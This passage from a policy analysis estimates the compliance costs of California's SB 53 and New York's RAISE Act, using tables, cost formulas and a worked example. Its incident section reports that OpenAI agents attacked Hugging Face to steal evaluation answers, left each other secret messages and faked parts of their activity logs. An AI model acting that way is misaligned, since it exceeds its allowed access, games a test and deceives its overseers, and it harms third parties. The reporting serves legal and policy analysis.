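| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes; later thought benefits probably outweighed costs | Endorsed | None listed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No formal stance, but asked for other ways to comply | None listed |
| Google | Opposed | Opposition through a trade group | Opposition through a trade group |
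| Meta | Opposed | Favourable statement after signing | Opposition through affiliated groups |
| xAI | Chief executive supported it | No public stance | No public stance |

The change between the first two columns is partly a result of how Wiener prepared the second bill. In July 2025, he wrote to Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies for their views, and most executives stayed publicly neutral, according to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported*. They may have stayed neutral because they believed SB 53 would cost little, or because their trade associations were arguing for them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) also cautions that some of the positions it lists may predate the September amendments, which made the bill less demanding.

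### Existing practice, duty by duty

Supporters and opponents of the bills both cited voluntary commitments. Wiener's office said in a California State Senate release that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", and Assemblymember Bores similarly said that most companies would have to change little under the RAISE Act. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), opponents of SB 1047 pointed out that many of their members had signed the White House commitments, which they presented as support for a national approach. But a company that has promised to test its models and write a safety plan may not already meet every duty in a statute.

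The table compares the current duties with what developers did before California enacted SB 53. "Common" means common among the leading developers, not among every company that might train a frontier model.

| Duty | Earlier practice | What the laws added |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Common, but some companies had none or a vague one | Ten required subjects, a yearly review, and 30 days to publish and justify changes |
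| Test for catastrophic risk | Common as a voluntary commitment | A public summary of results and of outside evaluators' role |
| Publish a system card | Common, with uneven content | Required contents, due no later than the model's release |
| Follow the framework | Voluntary | A penalty for failing to do so |
| Protect whistleblowers | Uneven | In California, an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors |
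| Summarize internal-use risks for the state | New | A summary every three months by default |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | New | Fixed deadlines, usually 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
| File a disclosure statement and pay the regulator's costs | New | New York only |

In the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act, legislators found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all developers were providing information that was "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. The legislators were justifying a law, and they cited no survey and named no companies. Their second finding does agree with what Anthropic told Newsom in 2024, that some companies still had no such policy and others had been vague about theirs.

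If some developers disclosed more than others, their incremental compliance costs also differ. A developer with a detailed framework and thorough system cards may only need to check them against the statute and fill some gaps. A developer with a vague two-page policy has to write most of a framework and may have to create the procedures it describes. An industry-wide average would overstate the first developer's cost and understate the second's.

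Developers can use their system cards as transparency reports under the laws, which reduces the extra work. But they must publish the reports no later than release. A company that used to publish its card a few weeks after a launch would have to finish it earlier or delay the launch, even if the card took no more hours to write.

Revising safety policies often could also become more expensive. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic called these policies "wet clay" because companies were still learning and changing them quickly. SB 53 requires developers to publish a justification for each material change to their frameworks. A developer that revises its framework four times a year has to write up to four justifications, so paperwork may be heaviest for the companies that experiment most.

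**Following the framework.** Before SB 53, a developer could break its own safety procedure without violating any law written for that purpose. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early version of an OpenAI model without the approval that internal safety rules required. This is one person's account, and the event predates the first published frameworks. It still shows why knowing that a company has a procedure is little help in estimating the cost of following it every time. A company that sometimes skipped a step to meet a launch date now has to allow time for that step.

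Developers may find this duty easier to accept in principle because the penalties are modest. Nolan quotes Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, who called them relatively weak even compared with those in the EU's AI Act.

**Whistleblowers.** OpenAI told The Markup in 2024 that its policy protected employees' right to raise issues, including with government agencies. Earlier that year, Vox had reported that departing OpenAI staff had to sign a promise not to criticise the company or lose their stock options. OpenAI said it had since removed those terms. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google asked companies to let staff report concerns anonymously to independent organisations, which suggests that such channels were not already common.

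California requires only an internal channel, which is less than they wanted. A company with a general ethics hotline may already have the software, but it would still have to check that the hotline accepts anonymous reports about catastrophic risk. It would also have to make sure that someone sends the monthly updates and briefs the directors each quarter, a schedule it probably doesn't follow now.

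The summaries for the state may be short, but the work behind them may take a long time because the framework must also cover internal use of models. A developer that already assesses the risks of internal use mainly has to write and send the summaries. One that has assessed its models only before public release has to develop a new kind of assessment, which could easily take more time than writing the four summaries a year.

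**Incidents.** Developers investigated safety problems before any state asked them to. The new requirements are to decide whether an event meets a legal definition and to report it to a government office by a deadline. When Anthropic asked for 15 days, it said it was drawing on its experience of deploying models. It was concerned more about when staff would have to do the work than about how many hours it would take. Ten hours of legal and technical work can burden a company more during an emergency than two weeks later, because the same people may be trying to contain the problem.

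### The European code as evidence

In August 2025, the RAISE Act's sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Bores, noted in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible* that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow the EU's code of practice. They argued that this disproved claims that the most advanced developers could not comply with safeguards like those in the RAISE Act, or that such safeguards were bad for business.

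The signatures are good evidence against the claim that compliance was impossible, because a company's lawyers would be unlikely to let it sign a code it could not follow. OpenAI had told Newsom ten days earlier that the code resembled many of the requirements California was considering.

The signatures show much less about cost. The code is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with the EU's binding AI Act, so a developer that declined to sign would still have had legal duties in Europe. Companies may also have signed because they needed to keep their European customers. They might accept an expensive set of rules to sell in a market of about 450 million people but object to the same expense for New York alone. Gounardes and Bores also issued their statement only weeks after the first companies signed, when nobody had much experience of following the code.

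The code reduces the incremental cost of the RAISE Act for companies that follow it. Suppose the act requires 2,500 hours of work from a developer, and 2,000 of those go into tests and documents that the developer already produces for Europe. The act then adds 500 hours, whether the European rules take 3,000 hours or 30,000, so a low incremental cost in New York does not mean that safety regulation is cheap overall. A developer that had not signed the code would have to show that its own practices overlap with the act to a similar degree.

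The sponsors' argument also applied to the June 2025 text, so it cannot show that companies were ready for duties that lawmakers added in 2026, such as New York's disclosure statement and its charge for the regulator's expenses. It also leaves open whether companies could accept the original act's ban on risky releases, since a company can agree to assess a risk without agreeing to let a state's courts judge its release decision.

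OpenAI argued that California should not repeat rules that developers already followed, while the sponsors argued that New York could safely adopt such rules for the same reason. Both arguments imply that developers would do most of the testing and writing anyway. The remaining burden is the cost of separate filings and deadlines, along with the risk of being sued by another government.

### How long voluntary practice would last

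A baseline is what a company would do in the future without the law, which may differ from what it does today. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic warned that developers "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" as they competed. Wiener had made the same argument for SB 1047, telling legislators that nobody knew "who will run these companies in a year or five years" or how much pressure they would be under to make a profit.

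If they were right, the incremental cost of the laws will grow even if the duties stay the same. Suppose a developer voluntarily spends 10,000 hours a year on risk assessments and system cards, and SB 53 raises this to 10,500. In the first year, the law adds 500 hours. If competition would otherwise have led the developer to cut its voluntary work to 6,000 hours by the fourth year, the law adds 4,500 hours in that year.

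The benefit grows with the cost, because the extra hours go to safety work that would not otherwise have happened. Supporters therefore can't easily argue both that SB 53 costs almost nothing because developers already comply and that it is needed because they might stop, though each claim can be true at a different time. A law that only formalizes current practice costs little and changes little at first, but it costs more if it later keeps companies doing work they would have abandoned.

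## Costs visible since California's law took effect

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, long enough to test some of the forecasts. Events so far show more about the kinds of work the law creates than about what that work costs. Developers have written binding frameworks, publicly defended their reading of them, and had to judge whether security incidents were reportable. Anthropic gave no hours or dollar amounts when it announced its framework, and neither did OpenAI when it answered an accusation that it had broken the law.

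### Anthropic's two safety documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 on 19 December 2025. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the risk that an AI system sabotages work or escapes control. It also describes how the company tests models for these risks, protects model weights and responds to safety incidents.

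Anthropic wrote in its announcement that much of the framework "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years", and pointed to its system cards and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023. The main change is that Anthropic will use the new framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while keeping the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that can go further than the law or differ from it.

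Having two documents creates extra work, because staff must keep them consistent and know which one applies. It also saves some work, because changing only the voluntary policy should not trigger SB 53's duty to publish a justification within 30 days. This eases Anthropic's earlier worry about rules that lock in safety policies too soon. Missing a target in the voluntary policy is not by itself a violation of SB 53, although the law still forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

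Rinehart's exercise with Claude produced an estimate of 400 to 600 hours for writing a safety protocol. Anthropic's account suggests that a company with a mature policy would need less time for the technical content, since its engineers would already have settled most of it. The legal share could be larger than in that estimate, because lawyers have to decide which promises to make binding and which to leave voluntary.

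Staff time records or an entry in the company's accounts would show what the framework cost to write. A warning to investors that AI laws might raise costs would not, since companies list such risks in securities filings whether or not they have spent anything. A job advertisement is somewhat better evidence because it shows that the company plans to pay a salary, but that salary may also cover compliance work on many other laws.

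Some hiring suggests demand for specialists. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists contributors who have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services. The regulator and the companies it oversees are evidently hiring from the same small field. The report does not describe the contributors' new jobs, so the moves cannot be counted as spending on SB 53.

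### A dispute over one clause

Within six weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of violating it. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. For models with that rating, the framework calls for safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research and hiding abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

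OpenAI answered that it was "confident in our compliance". It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts, it had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the report it released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

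Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found them unambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Neither a high benchmark score nor OpenAI's substitute tests can prove whether the new model crossed the line OpenAI had defined for itself. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

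Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation embarrassing given how little SB 53 requires. OpenAI could have rewritten the disputed clause before the launch and published a justification, which would probably have taken less effort than defending the clause afterwards.

The advance estimates mostly assume that a company writes its framework once and reviews it each year. The dispute suggests that at every release, the company must also check each conditional promise in the framework against the model's test results and keep a record that would persuade an outsider. If the check took 40 hours per release, it would add 80 hours a year for a company that released two models and 400 for one that released ten.

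A developer can reduce this work by making vaguer promises, which are easier to keep but invite disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. Singer and colleagues note that California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, so costs in the first year may differ from those in later years.

### Deciding whether an incident counts

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face while trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its role five days later. The attack was the most prominent test of California's incident rules. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for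 a report under SB 53.

That answer was not obvious in advance. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) analysed the definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found that only one category of critical safety incident could apply. That category covers models that deceive their developers and sets several conditions. They thought it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the evaluation was not designed to provoke such behaviour. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident showed materially increased catastrophic risk, because it had caused no physical injury and only limited financial harm.

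In July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, after Snow had testified, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation which found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. These findings strengthen the case that the agents were deceptive, but do not settle the question of catastrophic risk. Lawyers at a developer in this position would have to revisit their analysis whenever the engineers learned something new.

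The earlier formula for a developer's yearly cost included kE, the number of reportable events multiplied by the cost of handling each one. For the Hugging Face attack, k was zero on the state's reading, yet OpenAI still had a difficult legal question to answer. A better version of that term is

nQ + kE

where n is the number of events that a developer has to examine and Q is the average cost of deciding whether one qualifies.

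The number of events needing legal review, n, may be large. The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in November, and its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. At five hours of legal review each, 80 events would take 400 hours, well above the 100 to 150 hours that Claude allowed for all incident reporting in the first year. At half an hour each, they would take 40 hours. The complaint's introduction gives no period for the events. OpenAI's engineers presumably had to investigate them regardless of the law, so only the legal review would count as an incremental cost.

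Arnold and Llerena argue that the conditions are too complicated for an otherwise simple report. A company may be unable to tell whether a model deceived it until after the kind of investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. They propose that developers report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or expose safety failures, even if nobody was hurt. To limit the burden, they suggest longer deadlines for less urgent events, and a brief notice with details to follow when quick reporting would interfere with the response. This rule would produce more reports but make it easier to decide whether to report each event, so it would not necessarily cost more in total.

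The cost would rise sharply if states asked for a full account of each incident instead of a short statement. Arnold and Llerena list other things a government might want to know, such as how hard the test environment was to escape and how long the company took to notice. Answering those questions would require a research project. METR and Redwood Research covered only 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate.

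Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. If he is right, the fact that SB 53 did not require a report indicates little about how many reports the vetoed bill would have produced.

### What the state has received

The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has an online portal for incident reports and confidential summaries of risk from internal use. The web page that links to the portal, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, does not give the number of submissions. Individual reports are confidential, but the office will start releasing anonymized summaries of incident reports in 2027, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

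If ten large developers filed internal-use summaries on the default three-month schedule, they would have sent about 30 by early October 2026. The true number could be lower, because developers may set a different schedule.

According to Mission Local, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She was describing what legislators could see and did not accuse a particular company. Her remark supports a criticism in ARI's advocacy paper *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

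Cost estimates assume that companies do what the law requires. A developer that skipped a duty would save the money, and outsiders might not find out for years. Even an honest developer can spend little, because SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use but sets no minimum standard for the assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that rules of this kind encourage companies to assess less rigorously, or not at all. Low spending on the summaries could therefore mean that the duty is light or that the assessments are cursory.

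### Investigations and a lawsuit

In August 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, and his office is also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly, according to its press release *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

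California sued OpenAI in November. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and then obstructed the investigation. It says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. No court has ruled on these allegations. CyberScoop asked OpenAI for comment but printed no reply in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026).

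The complaint's first page cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 forbids similar conduct when the policy is the company's published framework.

The laws a state sues under affect how much of OpenAI's legal expense is attributable to SB 53. A state that can sue over a cyberattack under older, general laws might have done so without SB 53, in which case most of the cost of answering subpoenas and defending the suit is part of the baseline. SB 53 may still add to the cost indirectly, because the framework it requires companies to publish gives the state more promises to compare with their conduct.

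Legal disputes can require more work than routine compliance. The complaint lists eight lawyers under Bonta, and the 2026-27 budget gives his department eight positions for SB 53, although the lawyers may divide their time among many cases. If OpenAI put ten lawyers on its defence for three months, they would work about 5,200 hours, nearly twice Rinehart's highest first-year estimate for complying with the RAISE Act.

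Compliance estimates leave out the cost of disputes because they assume that a company which follows the rules won't have any. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that a company can believe it has complied and still have to defend itself. One way to include this risk is to multiply the hours a dispute would take by its probability. A 5 percent yearly chance of an investigation that takes 5,200 hours adds 260 hours to the expected annual cost. Nobody has enough experience with SB 53 to know whether 5 percent is too high or too low.

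### Getting ready for New York

Anthropic appears to have written its framework for more than one state, since it says the framework will also serve "other regulatory requirements". It published the framework on the day Hochul signed the RAISE Act, three months before New York's final text became law. New York requires more detail, so the company will still have to check the framework's wording against that law.

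Lawyers disagree about how much remains to be done. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write in *The new frontier* that the March amendment brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", apart from a few differences such as the shorter deadline for incident reports. The law firm Wiley calls the act "another unique state standard" in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Botero and Zweifel-Keegan are closer to the truth about documents, which a developer can largely reuse. Wiley's description fits incident reporting, since a report on the same event may be due in New York well before California.

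New York, California and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way, so one legal analysis should cover all three, but New York gives companies less time to report than California does. If the Hugging Face attack had qualified, the RAISE Act had been in force, and OpenAI had known enough to report the attack on 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed it, OpenAI would have had to report to New York within 72 hours, by Sunday 19 July. That was two days before OpenAI revealed its role. California's deadline would have been 31 July.

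New York requires a large developer's disclosure statement to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of the company and, if it is privately held, everyone who owned that much at any time in the past five years. A company with a stable group of owners could do this in an afternoon, but one that has raised money repeatedly through investment funds may need its lawyers to trace who ultimately held each stake.

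Wiley notes that New York's regulator may also require additional information after a critical safety incident. If it asked for the kind of detail that Arnold and Llerena want, each reportable incident would cost much more than the short report required by the statute would suggest. Developers cannot budget for that extra cost until the regulator proposes a rule.

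## Comparing the estimates and calculating one developer's added cost

A developer with revenue just over $500 million might spend about $636,000 more in its first year under New York's RAISE Act than it would have without the law. Roughly four-fifths of that would be its share of the regulator's costs, and the rest would be staff time. Under other reasonable assumptions, the total could be below $150,000 or above $1 million.

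One important input is the 2026-27 budget of the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which will administer the act. The New York State Senate's *Adopted Budget Report* (2026) lists it as $10.4 million.

### The figures side by side

| Figure | Bill version | Who pays | What it counts | Period | Method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.1 million, then $2 million a year | SB 53, July 2025 | California taxpayers | Department of Justice staff and consultants | First fiscal year, then each year | Agency forecast | Existing state budget |
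| Perhaps low millions a year | SB 53, September 2025 | California taxpayers | Office of Emergency Services | Each year | Committee forecast | Existing state budget |
| About $3.18 million, then $2.72 million a year | SB 53, enacted | California taxpayers | Safety work at three agencies | 2026-27, then each year | Adopted budget | Existing state budget |
| $2.5 million | SB 53, both 2025 versions | California taxpayers | Planning the CalCompute cluster | Once | Agency forecast | Existing state budget |
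| $10.4 million | RAISE, amended | Large developers, for work on the act | All of DIGIT's work | 2026-27 | Adopted budget | No earlier office |
| Tens of millions a year | Proposed California AI commission | Mostly AI companies | A new regulator, plus lawsuits | Each year | State analysts' judgement | Existing state budget |
| 1,070 to 2,810 hours, then 280 to 1,600 a year | RAISE, before passage | One developer | Mostly paperwork | First year, then each year | Language models | None stated |
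| 333 hours | Proposed federal reporting rule | One company | Reporting | Each year | Official total divided by 15 | None stated |
| $570,000 to $815,500 | Proposed federal reporting rule | One company | Not explained | Each year | One executive's claim | None stated |
| $27.4 billion | SB 1047 | Nobody | Investment in Bay Area AI startups | 2023 | Industry statistics | None, since it is not a change |
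| 111,259 jobs and $1.86 billion in tax | SB 1047 | Nobody | Employment in one research category | 2023 | Employment statistics | None, since it is not a change |
| More than $17 billion; more than $27 billion | RAISE, before passage | Nobody | Funding of New York AI companies | Not stated; since 2019 | Opponents' totals | None, since it is not a change |
| Up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations in New York | SB 53, enacted; RAISE, amended | A developer that breaks the law | Maximum penalty | Per violation | Statute | Zero for a company that complies |

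Two figures measure the same cost only if they cover the same payer, duties and period, and few pairs in the table do. California's forecasts and its 2026-27 budget come close because all cover public spending on SB 53, though the bill changed in between.

The two figures for the federal reporting rule are also both estimates of one company's yearly cost, and they differ sharply. Even at 1,140 hours, the highest language-model estimate in Rinehart's test, a company would have to pay $500 an hour to reach the executive's lower figure of $570,000.

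California's budget and DIGIT's are the same kind of figure, but they cover different amounts of work. Kaitlin Asrow, then New York's acting superintendent of financial services, told legislators that DIGIT would be a "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance" (Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). That is broader than administering the RAISE Act, so New York's AI safety law does not necessarily cost 3.3 times as much to run as California's, even though its budget is about 3.3 times as large.

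Estimates of state spending, staff hours and industry size measure different things, so they do not form one range. The highest first-year estimate for New York's RAISE Act is 2,810 hours of a developer's staff time, or $562,000 at $200 an hour. Encina's total for SB 1047 is almost 49,000 times as large, but it measures the $27.4 billion invested in Bay Area startups, not the cost of compliance. The two figures could therefore both be correct.

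### A formula for the added cost

For one developer in one year, the incremental cost is

I = (H − H₀) × r + X + A

H is the number of staff hours the law requires, and H₀ is the number the developer would have spent on the same duties anyway. The hourly cost, r, includes pay, benefits and overhead. X is new spending on outside services such as auditors and law firms, and A is the assessment the regulator charges.

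Analysts have to subtract the hours a developer already spends from the hours the law requires separately for each duty. Suppose a law requires 600 hours of risk assessment and 200 hours of preparation for incidents, and a developer already spends 900 hours on the first and none on the second. The law adds 200 hours of work, because extra risk assessment doesn't prepare the company to file an incident report. Subtracting the totals would give minus 100 hours, which wrongly implies that the law reduces the company's work.

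This formula excludes expected penalties because adding them to I would hide a trade-off. A developer that cuts its compliance staff lowers I but probably raises its chance of a penalty. A 2 percent yearly chance of paying $1 million, New York's maximum for a first violation, is an expected cost of $20,000 a year. The 2 percent is only an illustration, because New York has not begun to enforce its law.

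### A worked example

The example uses Rinehart's range of hours, although the models read drafts containing duties that the legislature later dropped. It also makes five assumptions:

- The developer has $500 million in revenue, roughly the least a company can have and still owe the full set of duties.
- An hour of staff time costs $200.
- The developer would have done 70 percent of the work without the law.
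- It buys no new outside services.
- DIGIT spends half its budget on the RAISE Act, and ten developers share that cost equally.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Hours the law requires | 1,070 | 2,810 |
| Cost at $200 an hour | $214,000 | $562,000 |
| Share of revenue | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| Hours left after removing 70 percent | 321 | 843 |
| Added labour cost | $64,200 | $168,600 |
| Regulator's assessment | $520,000 | $520,000 |
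| Total added cost | $584,200 | $688,600 |

The assessment costs three to eight times as much as the added labour, and it recurs, while much of the first-year work is done only once. In later years, the same 70 percent reduction cuts the models' range of 280 to 1,600 hours to 84 to 480 hours, which would cost $16,800 to $96,000. If DIGIT's spending stayed the same, the assessment would then make up 84 to 97 percent of the added cost.

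There is good evidence that leading developers already published safety frameworks and system cards, but none that this work covers 70 percent of the required hours. The share might be 90 percent for a company with thorough documents and close to zero for a newcomer.

### Better figures for wages and the regulator's budget

Official estimates often include the hours of work required but not the dollar cost. Rinehart notes that 76 of the 200 federal paperwork estimates the Government Accountability Office reviewed in 2018 had no dollar cost. The estimate for the federal AI reporting rule also had none.

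To estimate the cost of the state's privacy regulations, California's economists used hourly wages of $25.91 for office staff, $42.67 for compliance officers and $100.61 for lawyers. Their blended rate of $56.40 is the simple average of these wages, so it assumes that all three groups work equal hours. For programming work, they used $91.14. At the blended rate, the 843 hours in the high case would cost about $47,500 instead of $168,600.

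These rates are probably too low for a frontier developer. They describe workers across many businesses, and because they are wages, they would normally exclude benefits and overhead. Rinehart also gives market rates of $148 an hour for cybersecurity consultants and $395 for front-end engineers. The example's $200 an hour falls between these rates and amounts to $416,000 for a full-time year, which seems more realistic for a company that has to take AI specialists away from other work.

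The regulator's budget is easier to source, but it does not show how much of DIGIT's work concerns frontier AI. Governor Hochul requested $21.2 million for the office. According to the New York State Senate Democratic Majority's *Staff Analysis of the 2026-27 Executive Budget* (2026), DIGIT would also have overseen data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. The adopted budget left out the data-broker programme and cut the office's funding by $10.8 million. DIGIT kept its broader role in online safety, so assigning half of the budget to the RAISE Act is a guess.

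The full $10.4 million appears to be the most developers would pay for 2026-27, but the maximum may be higher. Hochul had also proposed $7 million for the office's staff, which does not appear in the adopted report. If that is a separate item and legislators approved it in full, the office could cost $17.4 million. The act also lets the state recover indirect costs, some of which may be elsewhere in the Department of Financial Services' budget.

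Actual spending may be much lower at first. Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, on 21 September, almost halfway through the fiscal year (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the act will be in force for only the last three months of that year. The first assessment could therefore be small even if the office later spends its full budget.

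The number of large frontier developers will soon be public. They must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and DIGIT must publish a list of those that do. The list will probably be short. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host or build products on other developers' models are not frontier developers, so they will not share the compliance costs.

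### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the midpoint of the models' first-year range, 1,940 hours. The 70 percent reduction leaves 582 hours, which cost $116,400. With the $520,000 assessment, the developer's added cost is $636,400. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption | Central case | Alternatives | Total added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of DIGIT's budget spent on the act | Half | A quarter; all | $376,400; $1,156,400 |
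| Outside audit | None | 1,600 auditor hours at $148; at $395 | $943,200; $1,338,400 |
| How developers share the regulator's costs | Equally | By revenue | $122,200 |
| Work already done | 70 percent | 90 percent; none | $558,800; $908,000 |
| Hourly cost of staff | $200 | $56.40; $395 | $552,800; $749,900 |
| Model releases in the year | Two | One; ten | $616,400; $796,400 |
| Hours required | 1,940 | 1,070; 2,810 | $584,200; $688,600 |

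The regulator's costs affect a developer's added cost more than any staff work the current law requires. The assessment would double to $1.04 million if five developers shared the regulator's costs instead of ten, or if DIGIT spent its whole budget on the act.

For a company near the $500 million revenue threshold, how the state divides the charge among developers could matter most. If the other nine developers averaged $50 billion in revenue and the state charged in proportion to revenue, the small company would owe about $5,800 instead of $520,000 under equal shares. The larger developers would owe an average of about $577,000, or roughly 0.001 percent of revenue, which is only $57,000 more.

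The audit row describes a possible future law, because neither state currently requires an audit. It assumes that four auditors work for ten weeks and that the developer's own staff spend 350 hours helping them, which is the middle of Claude's estimate for an earlier draft. The total could be higher if qualified auditors are scarce. New York may bring audits back, since a proposed second version of its law would require independent, state-licensed ones, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Spangler reports that Hochul has also said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch". The hour estimates for the RAISE Act don't include the engineering work a kill switch would take.

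The release row is based on an estimate of 100 extra hours per release for legal review of the transparency report and for checking the framework against test results. At that rate, a company that releases ten models a year would spend $160,000 more than one that releases two. A substantially modified version of an existing model counts as a release, so frequent updates could be expensive if the developer's framework sets a low threshold for substantial modification.

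Without the assessment, the labour cost depends most on the baseline, the share of the work that developers already do. The cost rises tenfold, from $38,800 to $388,000, if they already do none of the work rather than 90 percent. Moving from the lowest hourly rate to the highest raises it sevenfold, and moving from the models' lowest estimate of the hours to their highest raises it 2.6 times. Knowing what developers already do would therefore help more than a better count of the required hours.

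### What New York adds after California

A company that already complies with SB 53 has done most of the work needed to comply with New York's RAISE Act. New York requires more detail, so Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* slightly overstates the similarity when it describes the two laws' frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

A rough estimate of the overlap can start with Claude's hours for the duties that remain in the amended act. The hours for transparency reports, internal-use summaries and the disclosure statement are assumptions, because those duties were not in the draft Claude read. The whole last column, which shows the hours left for a company that already complies in California, is also an assumption.

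| New York duty | Hours from nothing | Hours after complying with SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | 500 | 25 |
| Publication and redaction | 175 | 15 |
| Two transparency reports | 200 | 10 |
| Four internal-use summaries | 80 | 10 |
| Incident reporting | 125 | 50 |
| Legal and compliance oversight | 275 | 50 |
| Disclosure statement | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | 1,375 | 180 |

On these assumptions, work for California covers about 87 percent of the hours New York requires. The remaining 180 hours cost $36,000 at $200 an hour. Incident reporting overlaps only slightly because New York sets a 72-hour deadline. A company that added up separate estimates for the two states would count 1,195 hours twice.

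The disclosure statement may take a publicly traded developer less than 20 hours. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, such a developer has to name only those who own at least half of it, while a private company has to list past and present owners of 5 percent or more.

The overlap could shrink if DIGIT requires its own forms or more frequent reports. At 50 percent overlap, New York would add about 690 hours, or $137,500. The assessment would still be the larger cost, because California charges no fee that could offset it. With 87 percent overlap and a $520,000 assessment, the assessment would make up about 94 percent of New York's added cost.

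The overlap is smaller for a company that complies with New York's law first, because it would still have to set up California's whistleblower process.

### Why a delay could cost more than the paperwork

These figures exclude what a developer loses if a law delays a model's release. Suppose the company in the example expects a new model to add $50 million a year in profit, or about $960,000 a week. If it loses that profit for as long as the model is late, a delay of less than five days would cost as much as its $636,400 in added labour and fees. The loss would be smaller if customers waited, and larger if they signed long contracts with a competitor.

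Staff hours are a poor guide to delay because legal work holds up a launch only if it is the last task to finish. A lawyer's 40-hour review of a transparency report can delay a launch by a week if it starts on the planned release date, while ten people may spend 400 hours on the same report without causing any delay if they work while engineers finish their tests.

Under the current laws, a late transparency report, New York's disclosure statement or an unpaid assessment could delay a model's release. A well-organised company can prepare for these requirements. The proposed second RAISE Act, which StateScoop says could limit the computing resources AI companies use, would be harder to plan around. A developer short of computing power might release a model months late even if it completed its paperwork quickly.

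To measure delay, a researcher would need the date a model was otherwise ready, its release date, and evidence that the law caused the gap. The two dates alone would not be enough, because developers often postpone releases for more testing or for lack of computing power. The figures from Rinehart, California's analysts and Encina are consistent with both no delay and a ten-week delay.
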